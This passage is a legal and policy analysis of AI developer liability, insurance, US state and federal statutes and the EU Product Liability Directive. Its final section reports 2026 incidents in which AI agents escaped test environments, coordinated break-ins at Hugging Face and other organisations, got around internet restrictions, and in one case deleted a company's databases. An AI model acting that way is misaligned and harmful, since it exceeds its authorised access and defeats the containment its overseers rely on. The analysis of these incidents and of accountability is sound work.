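The historical record also suggests that insurers do much better with risks they have recognised. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, American insurers typically covered terrorism in ordinary commercial policies at no extra charge, and the attacks then cost them $32.5 billion. Life insurers, who model epidemics, coped fairly well with Covid-19, but insurers covering lost business income did not expect long lockdowns and took heavy losses. Trout would therefore require the AI insurer to search systematically for new threats.

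A second objection is that insurers would lobby to limit developers' liability, since this would reduce their costs. Trout cites a study of American tort reforms in the 1970s and 1980s that found surprisingly little influence from the insurance lobby. He also notes that American courts tend to award more against defendants who have insurance. But the study covered ordinary insurers with customers in many industries. A mutual owned by a few AI developers would have the same political interests as its owners, who already lobby on their own behalf.

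Private inspection could also displace public regulation, because legislators may see less need to build a capable public agency if an insurer seems to have the problem under control. Trout replies that private rules can prepare the way for public ones, as happened with airbags, and that the threat of government action helps keep private regulators honest. The nuclear example supports his second point, but it also suggests that the government has to be able to carry out the threat. When INPO wanted to remove a plant's managers, it could turn to an agency that could shut the plant down. A mutual for AI developers would need a similar agency behind it, particularly if its largest member refused to comply.

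The most basic objection is that insurers set premiums by what their customers will have to pay, which may be much less than the harm those customers cause. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, responded to a draft that had recommended insurance as a way to make AI companies pay for the harm they cause others. They argued that insurance probably won't do this without liability. A company that doesn't expect to be held liable has no reason to buy cover. A law can require it to buy cover, but if courts rarely make such companies pay, the premium won't reflect the danger.

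In the earlier example of an attack that stops card payments, suppose shops lose $5 billion but the economic loss rule limits their successful claims to $100 million. An insurer would base its premium on the $100 million and have little reason to pay for precautions against the other $4.9 billion in losses. For the same reason, Weil and Arnold oppose giving developers immunity in return for publishing safety information or accepting outside evaluations.

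Trout's preferred rules would answer much of the objection for a narrow set of catastrophes, because developers would be strictly liable for them up to a limit. Compulsory insurance under current law would not, because the insurer would pay only for negligence and product liability claims that succeeded.

Weil and Arnold also say that a tax on AI risk would be impractical because nobody can measure the risk in advance. Compulsory insurance faces the same difficulty, since an insurer would have to measure the risk to set its premium. The best answer is probably that an insurer loses its own money if it underestimates the risk, so it has a stronger reason than a tax office to keep improving its estimate. But if the policy pays out at most $2 billion, the insurer would charge the same premium for a $2 trillion accident as for an equally likely $2 billion one.

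## How do new statutes change developers' exposure to liability?

An insurer's premium depends on what courts make its customers pay, and legislatures can change that without waiting for an accident. In Shavell's model, a company's incentive to take care depends partly on q, its chance of having to pay for an accident. A statute can raise q by removing a defence or lower it by protecting audited developers from liability. A federal law that overrides state tort law could lower q in every state at once.

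### Blaming the AI

California's AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, bars defendants who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing as a defence that the AI "autonomously caused the harm" (Public.Law, *Civil Code section 1714.46*). The rule therefore applies to businesses that use AI, such as a warehouse owner, as well as to developers.

Very few defendants had tried this defence. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for state senators, reported no known case in which it had succeeded. The analysis cited Air Canada, which argued before a Canadian tribunal that its chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay a passenger C$812 over the chatbot's wrong advice about bereavement fares.

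TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because they feared that courts would read it as excluding all evidence about an AI system's behaviour. Legislators amended it in September 2025, and the final text lets defendants offer evidence on causation and foreseeability. Defendants can also show that other people were partly to blame, according to AGORA, a database of AI laws.

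These exceptions let defendants make much the same argument in another form. The developer in the warehouse case can't tell a jury that the agent switched off the fans by itself, but it can still say that nobody could have foreseen an agent doing so. AB 316 doesn't bar that argument, though the test log would disprove it.

AB 316 may matter more as agents become more autonomous. A third party's intervening crime can sometimes excuse a careless defendant, and the law should prevent a developer from arguing that its own model's actions excuse it in the same way.

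### Safety duties as evidence of negligence

A statute can also support a claim of negligence per se, which some plaintiffs suing OpenAI already make. California's Evidence Code presumes that a defendant was negligent if it broke a safety law, the breach caused the injury, and the law was meant to prevent that kind of injury to that kind of person. The defendant can rebut the presumption by showing that it did what a prudent person trying to obey the law would have done.

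SB 53, California's 2025 law on frontier models, creates duties that a plaintiff might cite in a negligence claim. It requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. Only the attorney general can seek the law's penalties, which are at most $1 million per violation, but that doesn't necessarily stop a private plaintiff from citing a breach. Suppose a developer promises in its framework to test whether each new model can help with biological weapons, but skips the test for one model, and a terrorist uses that model in a biological attack that kills 60 people. The victims' families could argue that the court should presume the developer was negligent. They would still have to show that the test would have led the developer to prevent the attack.

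The delivery driver probably couldn't use SB 53, because it concerns incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The law also lets each developer write much of the standard it must meet. Plaintiffs can more easily show that a developer broke a specific promise than a vague one, so its lawyers have a reason to prefer vagueness.

SB 243, a California law on companion chatbots, requires operators to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. People injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is more. A family in the Raines' position could rely on that duty without persuading a court that reasonable care required a protocol, though OpenAI might dispute that ChatGPT is a companion chatbot.

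### Can plaintiffs use the Illinois audits?

Illinois legislators passed SB 315, a frontier safety bill much like SB 53, in May 2026. The Illinois bill also requires frontier developers with revenue above $500 million to undergo a yearly independent audit. California dropped a similar requirement from an early version of SB 53. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection summarises the Illinois bill in its July analysis, *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026), and notes that Governor JB Pritzker had signalled he would sign it.

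The auditor must report any material departure from the bill's requirements and assess the developer's internal controls. The Illinois attorney general and the state's emergency management agency can see the full report, and the developer must publish a high-level summary. The committee's account doesn't mention a special right for private plaintiffs to see the full report or a rule against using it in court.

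Unless the statute contains such a rule, ordinary procedure would apply. A plaintiff could quote the public summary in a complaint and request the full report in discovery. The developer would struggle to call the report confidential legal advice, since the law requires it and state officials can read it. The developer might object that the report is hearsay, an out-of-court statement offered to prove that its contents are true. The plaintiff might then have to call the auditor as a witness. The plaintiff could more easily use the report only to show that the developer had been warned. That would make it harder for the developer to deny that it foresaw the harm, and could support a claim for punitive damages.

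### How SB 813 lost its liability shield

California's SB 813 began as an attempt to reward developers for accepting private oversight. Its liability protection shrank as legislators revised it.

| Version | What the developer would gain | Effect on the delivery driver's negligence claim |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March 2025 | A complete defence to injury and property damage claims if the model was certified, except for intentional misconduct | She would lose if the agent was certified when she was poisoned |
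| 1 May 2025 | A presumption that a certified developer took reasonable care | She could rebut it with the test log |
| Signed 9 September 2026 | The audit is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case | The jury would weigh the audit against the test log |

The first row comes from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2025). The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) called this defence "civil immunity" and noted that the bill's sponsor, the organisation Fathom, hoped to become one of the certifiers. The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the weaker presumption that replaced it. The change reduced developers' protection much more than it sounds, because a plaintiff suing for negligence already has to prove that the defendant was careless, so a presumption of care adds little, and strict liability doesn't depend on care.

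The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), provides no immunity or presumption. Developers don't have to undergo an audit, and failing to meet a standard doesn't create liability by itself. In a suit over harm from AI, the fact that an audit took place under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. A law firm's article, Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, calls the phrase unclear but suggests courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor.

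Read literally, the clause makes it relevant that an audit happened, whatever the auditor found. But a jury would struggle to decide how much weight to give an audit without knowing its results, so if a developer relies on one, the plaintiff will probably read the worst findings to the jury.

A companion law, AB 1405, affects how useful those findings will be by regulating auditors. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), auditors must register with the state and can't audit a company if a financial or business interest would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. They also can't negotiate for a job with the company while auditing it. According to Mondaq, they can't review their own earlier work, and they must keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years. Each report must cover the deficiencies the auditor found, how to fix them, and whether the company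 followed its own safety standards. An auditor that breaks the rules can lose its registration and be referred to the attorney general.

The ten-year rule is useful to plaintiffs because lawsuits are slow and companies discard documents. But these audits examine the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so a clean report doesn't prove that a model is safe. The scheme will also take time to start. AB 1405 set a 2029 deadline for the register of auditors, and Governor Gavin Newsom moved the deadline up to 2027 in an order of 18 September.

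### Ball's trade

Dean Ball, a policy researcher who was then a fellow at Fathom, made the fullest case for giving developers liability protection in exchange for oversight. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposed that governments license private bodies to check whether developers meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and developers that joined would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models.

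Ball thinks conventional regulation would adapt too slowly. Developers update their models almost weekly, and legal definitions of a "frontier model" soon go out of date, so he proposes overseeing the whole company rather than individual models. Several private bodies could try different methods and compete. They could also help developers share safety research, which the companies might hesitate to do directly because of antitrust law.

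His protection is narrower than the one in SB 813's first draft. The delivery driver could still sue the developer, because the warehouse owner didn't misuse the agent, but someone injured by a criminal who used the model couldn't sue the developer.

Offering developers relief from liability in exchange for regular inspections is sensible for misuse, because tort law already works badly there. Victims might benefit more from the inspections than from a claim they probably can't use.

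The main objection is that the protection is valuable to developers only if they face a serious threat of lawsuits. Suppose oversight costs a developer $30 million a year. It will join if it would otherwise expect to pay $100 million a year in misuse claims, but not if it would expect to pay only $10 million, so the scheme fails where liability is already weak. Once a developer joins, taking precautions beyond those the private body requires no longer reduces what it pays in misuse damages. The Senate Judiciary Committee made a similar point about immunity in general, and added that it forces injured people to bear losses they didn't cause.

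Ball can answer that a developer would still fear losing its certification, but the strength of that deterrent depends on how willing the private body is to withdraw it. A certifier that competes for developers' fees has a reason to be lenient, and unlike an insurer it doesn't pay when it misjudges a risk. Ball's proposal includes safeguards against such a race to the bottom. SB 813's first draft also included one, which let the attorney general remove a certifier after a certified model caused significant harm. Removing the certifier would not have helped the people harmed, because the defence applied to any model certified at the time of their injuries.

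The trade also costs outsiders information. If a certificate lets a judge dismiss a case early, nobody gets to discovery.

### Overriding state law

A federal statute can override, or pre-empt, state tort law. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that included a ten-year ban on states enforcing laws that regulate AI. The Senate voted 99–1 in July to remove the ban. The House text exempted general laws that treat AI like anything else, so it would probably have blocked AB 316, which is specifically about AI, but not ordinary negligence claims.

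In December 2025, President Trump ordered his administration to work with Congress on a "minimally burdensome national standard", Hindustan Times reports. In March 2026, the White House recommended that Congress stop states from penalising developers for other people's unlawful use of their models. The recommendation resembles Ball's protection, except that developers wouldn't have to accept certified oversight in return.

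In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act. According to the Assembly committee, it would make large frontier developers hire a federally licensed auditor twice a year and give the auditor unredacted records. A 2025 Senate bill, the AI LEAD Act, would help plaintiffs by creating a federal liability claim that treats AI systems as products, and it would let states set stricter rules. Congress has passed neither bill.

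A federal AI law that overrides state "requirements" could end many negligence suits without mentioning them, unless Congress expressly preserved them. Federal law already bars states from adding "requirements" to those that federal regulators set for medical devices. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court held that tort duties count as requirements, so a man injured when a heart catheter burst couldn't sue over a design that regulators had approved. The law on prescription drugs has no such clause. A year later, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court let a musician who had lost part of her arm keep her award, even though regulators had approved the drug's label.

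Losing those suits would be easier to justify if federal regulators examined models as closely as they examined the catheter. An audit that checks whether a developer followed its own framework is a much weaker substitute.

The prospect of a federal law can also discourage states from passing their own. Florida's Senate approved an "AI bill of rights" in 2026, but it died in the state House, whose speaker thought regulation was better left to the federal government.

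### The European Union

The European Union has moved in the opposite direction. Its revised Product Liability Directive applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026, and member states had until that date to write it into national law. It expressly covers software, whether installed or used over the internet, so OpenAI couldn't avoid the directive by calling ChatGPT a service. Liability is strict, and a company can't limit it through its terms of use.

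The directive also helps claimants with evidence. Someone who shows that a claim is plausible can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant documents, within limits that protect trade secrets. The court presumes that the product was defective if:

- the company doesn't hand over what the court ordered;
- the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage.

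A separate rule covers products so complex that the claimant would find it excessively difficult to prove a defect or a causal link. The claimant then only has to show that the defect or link is likely, and the court presumes it. The company can rebut any of these presumptions. They should matter more for AI than for most products, because even a model's developer may be unable to explain why it gave a particular answer. They also make it riskier for a developer to withhold test logs, but it is unclear whether they make it riskier not to keep logs in the first place.

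On misuse, the directive is nearly the opposite of Ball's proposal. If a defect and a third party's act both contributed to the damage, the company still owes the victim the full amount. So a developer whose agent had a security flaw couldn't reduce its liability by blaming the hacker who exploited the flaw.

Still, only individuals can claim under the directive, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that they don't use solely for work, and loss of data that they don't use for work at all. The shops in the earlier example that lost a week of card payments would get nothing. The directive probably wouldn't cover a model that escaped before release, because its developer hadn't put it on the market.

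The directive also doesn't treat information as a product. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled, under the old directive, that printing harmful health advice didn't make a newspaper a defective product. AI developers may argue that a chatbot's advice is no different. The best reply is probably that the defect lies in the software that generated the advice.

Companies can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may restrict this defence. The defence could be important for frontier models because there is no reliable test for some of the most worrying behaviour, such as deception.

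A second proposal, the AI Liability Directive, would have helped people who sue for negligence under national law. The European Commission's 2022 draft would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk AI systems and presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault caused the system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Businesses, and people with purely financial losses, therefore still depend on the differing laws of 27 countries.

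### What the companies lobbied for

Developers' lobbying might show whether fear of lawsuits makes them take more care. The record is hard to interpret, partly because much of the lobbying comes from trade groups that also represent businesses that only use AI.

| Bill | Effect on liability | Support | Opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 316 | Removes a defence | Unions, consumer lawyers | TechNet, California Chamber of Commerce |
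| SB 813, first draft | Protects certified developers | Fathom, 21 individuals | California Chamber of Commerce, consumer lawyers |
| SB 813 and AB 1405, as signed | Audits become evidence | OpenAI | Business Software Alliance |
| Illinois SB 315 | Audits may help plaintiffs | OpenAI, Anthropic | |

The Chamber of Commerce opposed a bill that would have given its members a liability shield. It may have expected lawsuits to cost less than certification, or feared that voluntary certification would become compulsory.

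OpenAI's support for the two California laws is weak evidence of anything. It announced its support in a blog post on the day Newsom signed them, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026), and in the same post urged Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements. It wasn't among the registered supporters of SB 813 in July. A company might back audits because it takes safety seriously, because it can afford them more easily than its smaller rivals can, or because it hopes Congress will copy a version it can accept.

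Another Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have protected frontier developers from liability for disasters, such as the deaths of 100 people, if they had published safety reports and hadn't caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. *Wired* reported in April 2026 that OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. OpenAI's support suggests that it expects liability to be expensive, but doesn't show that liability would change which models it releases or when.

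Anthropic's position has changed. In 2024 it asked California to amend SB 1047, a broader safety bill that Newsom later vetoed, so that the state would rely less on enforcement before any harm and more on holding developers liable after a catastrophe. In June 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified third parties, with the government able to block the release of models that fail. The change suggests that Anthropic had become less confident that the threat of damages would prevent a catastrophe, although Amodei may have had other reasons for it.

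## How did liability and insurance respond to the AI agent break-ins of 2026?

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when some of its agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) attributes the break-in mainly to an unreleased research model running with reduced safeguards. Two staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents coordinated the hack among themselves over several days. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says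 Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). In June, an OpenAI agent had also opened non-public files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that it had seen patient records, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

These were warning incidents. They did little measurable harm but showed that developers couldn't reliably contain their own agents.

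### Five months of responses

| Date in 2026 | Response |
|---|---|
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses the Hugging Face break-in |
| 28 July | Hugging Face's chief executive asks OpenAI for records and computing power |
| 30 July | Anthropic discloses its three breaches |
| 18 August | OpenAI says it has paused some training for two weeks |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and METR and Redwood publish theirs |
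| 27 August | Reuters reports that insurers are reviewing their cyber policies |
| 31 August | Anthropic says it has halted some security tests and paused some training |
| By 11 September | Senator Josh Hawley opens an inquiry into the Hugging Face break-in |
| 10 September | OpenAI tells the Australian government about the Medicare breach |
| 25 September | OpenAI pauses training of its most capable models |
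| 28 September | The press reports that OpenAI has shelved GPT-6.1 Astra; Florida asks for an injunction |
| 29 September | An advocacy group sues over the Hugging Face break-in; OpenAI apologises to Australia |
| 30 September | An official confirms a Federal Trade Commission inquiry into several developers |
| October | OpenAI appears before an Australian parliamentary inquiry |
| 10 November | Australia announces a new AI regulator and mandatory reporting |
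| 12 November | Four advocacy groups sue five developers, partly over the break-ins |
| 3 December | A London law firm writes that few cyber policies exclude AI attacks |

Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports the Senate inquiry, and Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026) reports the Federal Trade Commission's. Axios reports that the commission began its inquiry before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, so the inquiry can't have been a response to that disclosure.

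The table contains no settlements or insurance claims. That is weak evidence that there were none, because companies usually keep both private.

OpenAI disclosed the break-in eight days after it ended and published a plan to prevent another within about six weeks. The first lawsuit over the break-in took 11 weeks, and Hugging Face didn't file it.

### What a victim would have to prove

A company in Hugging Face's position could consider several claims under American law:

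| Claim | What the developer must have done | What loss the victim must show |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Taken less than reasonable care | Real damage, and usually more than lost money |
| Trespass to a computer, in California | Intentionally interfered with the computer | Damage to the computer or to how it works |
| Federal hacking statute | Intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation | Usually at least $5,000 in a year, which can include the cost of investigating |
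| California hacking statute | Knowingly accessed a computer without permission, or caused someone else to | Some damage or loss, which can include the cost of checking the system |
| Breach of contract | Broken a term, whether or not it meant to | A loss from the breach, up to any limit in the contract |

Negligence in running the tests looks like the strongest of these, and OpenAI has published much of the evidence for it. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the agents' behaviour first emerged in OpenAI's research environment that month. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, OpenAI says that the guardrails on its released products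 would have detected the incident as unsafe. A plaintiff could cite those guardrails as a precaution that OpenAI should have taken.

OpenAI could answer that a test of hacking ability is useless if safeguards stop the model from hacking. That is a fair reason to remove a safeguard that blocks the model, but a much weaker reason to omit one that alerts a human.

Hugging Face would have more trouble with damages. It could add up what it spent on investigators and staff time, but OpenAI could argue that these are purely financial losses, which the economic loss rule generally excludes from negligence claims. Hugging Face would have to argue that altering its systems counts as property damage.

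A trespass claim has a similar problem. In *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003), a former employee had sent emails criticising the company to thousands of Intel's staff. The California Supreme Court found no trespass because the emails hadn't damaged Intel's computers or impaired how they worked. A trespass claim over an agent that copied a file and left might fail for the same reason.

The federal hacking statute avoids part of this difficulty by counting investigation costs as a loss. But it bars civil claims under it for negligent software design, so a victim can't use it to sue over a badly trained model without showing intentional access.

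A contract claim would depend on who had agreed to what. OpenAI publishes some models on Hugging Face, so it has presumably accepted Hugging Face's terms of service and might have broken them. The Australian government had no obvious contract of that kind. If a developer hires an outside company to run its tests, their contract may say which of them pays for the damage if an agent escapes, but it can't limit what someone outside the contract can claim from either.

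### Who knew?

Both hacking statutes require intent or knowledge, which is hard to establish when no human decided to break in. OpenAI has said its models acted without malice, "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem" (Fortune, 2026). Lack of malice is a weak defence, because a person who breaks into a computer out of curiosity can violate both statutes. But a court must still find that a person or company meant to enter Hugging Face's systems, and no one at OpenAI appears to have meant to.

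In its lawsuit of 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a public interest law group, tries to get around this in two ways. It alleges that the agents "knowingly" entered without permission, and that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the entry with actual knowledge or "in willful blindness", as Lotz reports in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

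The first theory treats an agent's knowledge as the company's, much as courts often do with an employee's. In August, an appeals court ruled that a person, not an AI agent, does the "accessing." That counts against the theory, although the ruling concerned the federal statute and LASST relies on California's. AB 316 stops OpenAI from blaming the AI, but LASST still has to prove knowledge as part of its own case.

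Wilful blindness generally means that someone believed a fact was very likely and deliberately avoided confirming it. Overlooking a warning is carelessness, which isn't enough. LASST has somewhat better evidence in OpenAI's decision to disable its cyber guardrails and give agents tasks they couldn't solve as intended. Those choices were deliberate, but they don't show that anyone expected the agents to attack another company.

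After these reports, a developer that runs a similar test with similar containment will find it harder to claim it didn't know its agents might attack outsiders. The disclosures could therefore make both negligence law and the hacking statutes stronger deterrents, even if LASST loses.

LASST may well lose before a court considers any of this. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit", according to ABC News' *AI safety group sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). LASST wasn't hacked, so it relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and says it lost resources because it had to educate regulators and the public about the break-in. California accepts diverted staff time as a loss in some cases, but OpenAI can argue that LASST explains the dangers of AI anyway.

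LASST is asking for an injunction that would, in part, bar OpenAI from "knowingly" causing unauthorised access. Doing so is already illegal, and the ban wouldn't cover an escape that nobody intended. LASST's founder, Tyler Whitmer, hopes an injunction would also make developers change how they build and test agents. The order would have to specify those changes to be much use.

### Why the victims stayed out of court

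Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, has called the break-in a crime. But according to a Russian account of his CNN interview, *Hugging Face потребовала от OpenAI $100 млн после инцидента с ИИ-атакой* (2026), he said his company has about 200 employees and neither the resources nor the desire for a long legal fight with a leading AI developer. He also thought cooperation mattered more than confrontation.

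Instead of seeking damages, Delangue asked OpenAI to release full records of what the agents did and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defence. Jacobs notes in *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* that OpenAI hadn't publicly agreed to either request. Hugging Face would be very unlikely to win anything like $100 million in court for its cleanup costs, so asking may have been the better strategy even if it gets only a fraction of that amount.

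Hugging Face also has commercial reasons to stay on good terms with OpenAI, since its business depends on AI companies publishing models on its site. A lawsuit would let OpenAI demand Hugging Face's security records in discovery and argue that weak defences were partly to blame. Delangue could still change his mind, because the federal hacking statute gives a victim two years to sue and California's gives three.

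According to *Even After an AI Cyberattack* (Bolt, 2026), he has also argued that existing cyber laws are probably sufficient for AI. But civil liability under those laws depends largely on victims being willing to sue, and he is unwilling to do so.

The Australian government couldn't have sued at first because it didn't know about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent opened the files on 19 June, and that OpenAI had logged the breach by 12 August but notified the government on 10 September, 83 days after the breach. OpenAI later apologised, according to SBS News' *OpenAI apologises for AI models that breached Australian government websites* (2026). It told the parliamentary inquiry that its first responses "fell short", according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

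The police didn't investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* also says the agent broke no current law, a different explanation that no court has tested. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the breach minor, and OpenAI isn't expected to face a penalty.

### How insurers reacted

Insurers responded mainly by reviewing the wording of their policies. Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies*, based partly on interviews with eight executives, names MSIG, QBE and Beazley among the companies doing so. They want to know whether an autonomous agent counts as an attacker and who is liable for what it does. Reuters also notes that the break-ins caused no reported damage, so insurers had little to pay for or to base a price on.

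A cyber policy would probably cover a victim like Hugging Face. *When AI Goes Rogue* (3 December 2026), an article by the law firm Stewarts, explains that these policies typically cover unauthorised access, whoever or whatever is responsible. Insurers haven't widely adopted AI exclusions for such attacks, and Stewarts expects brokers and customers to resist them fiercely. Mondaq's *When AI Goes Off-Script* expresses more doubt that an autonomous agent's actions trigger existing policies. Stewarts' argument is stronger for the Hugging Face break-in, which clearly involved unauthorised access.

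Cover is less certain when a company's own agent does the damage. In April 2026 a coding agent with valid credentials deleted a software company's databases and backups in nine seconds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026). There was no intruder, so a policy written for intrusions might not pay. Some cyber insurers now expressly cover AI failures, but often with a low limit, such as $500,000 under a $5 million policy.

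The developer is also in a weaker position than the victim. Stewarts notes that a developer's own cyber policy won't automatically cover an attack by its agent on someone else. Its errors and omissions policy might, but generally only if the victim alleges a wrongful act by the developer. The insurer therefore needs much the same evidence of human fault as a court.

Mondaq suggests that insurers should start asking whether a named person is accountable for each autonomous system and what stops it from reaching other systems. Those questions could have exposed weaknesses in OpenAI's tests. But they are meant for businesses that use AI and buy cyber insurance, and there is no public evidence that an insurer asked OpenAI or Anthropic these questions after the break-ins. Standard cyber security checks may not be enough. Hinton reports that, according to AI risk specialist Erin Kenneally, they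 didn't help in 92% of AI incidents.

### Why did the developers pause?

OpenAI and Anthropic cited security and control as the reasons for their pauses. OpenAI announced its two-week training pause in August while rewriting its safety rules, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Anthropic wrote in its post *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and, for several weeks, its riskier training environments.

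Accounts differ on why OpenAI paused training of its top models in September. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) traces the pause to an agent that got around internet restrictions on 20 September. Associated Press links it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Either way, another containment failure triggered the pause. Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) says OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

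None of these explanations mentions lawsuits or insurance. Both could still have played a part, since a company has little reason to say that it fears being sued. David Sacks has blamed product liability for the calls to slow down, but without inside evidence.

The order of events doesn't show whether litigation caused the pauses either. OpenAI's August pause came before LASST sued, and its September pause came before Florida asked for an injunction, so neither filing caused the pause that preceded it. But Florida's original lawsuit was already pending, and OpenAI may have expected more litigation. OpenAI later cited the September pause in its response to Florida, which shows that the pause was useful in the dispute but doesn't establish why OpenAI paused.

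Compensation for a break-in like the one at Hugging Face would be far too small to justify a long pause. Suppose Hugging Face spent $2 million responding to it. Anthropic takes in that much in about 15 minutes, and by the earlier estimate, delaying one of its releases by four weeks would cost $260 million. The cost of OpenAI's pauses isn't public. If liability influenced the developers, it probably did so by making them fear a much worse incident or a court order restricting development.

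They also had to worry about customers, who don't want an agent that attacks other companies, and about Congress and foreign governments, which were asking questions. Altman said that the world "deserves confidence" that American AI companies will act responsibly, according to ABC News. OpenAI's leaders may also simply have been alarmed by what their agents had done. The public evidence doesn't show which of these motives led to the pauses, and it doesn't clearly show that courts or insurers contributed.

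### A large warning and a small bill

A court would base compensation for the Hugging Face break-in on Hugging Face's losses. The award would be the same whether the agents had come close to causing a disaster or could never have done anything worse. Weil's proposed punitive damages are meant to make developers pay for the risk of greater harm, but no court has adopted them.

In a personal post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators called the break-in "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last one. If that is right, waiting for an incident with larger damages would be a terrible way to learn about the risks. Even if the investigator is too pessimistic, other developers learned far more about their risks from the break-in than they would have from a $2 million judgment.

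Most of that information came from OpenAI and the investigators it invited, not from discovery. The investigators spent a total of six days at its offices and published their report about six weeks after the break-in, much sooner than a lawsuit could have produced one. But OpenAI limited their review to the events of 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune (2026), even though the behaviour had emerged in May. A court could order OpenAI to hand over documents from the earlier period, but only if a lawsuit reached discovery.

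METR wants independent investigators to look for the root causes of such incidents. The Decoder reports that the investigators would need to run the models themselves, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. This is closer to how engineers investigate accidents than to a lawsuit. It doesn't require a victim who has lost money, but it needs the developer's consent unless a law gives investigators the right to enter.

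Australia is preparing a law that would make developers report breaches and let a new regulator examine their models. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review two months after it learned of the Medicare breach, although the breach had cost it very little. Companies that report promptly should receive some protection from penalties, which would reduce their incentive to keep quiet. But Reuters reports that the government does not plan to introduce the law until 2027. OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome mandatory reporting, and acknowledged that for now they can choose whether to tell a victim.
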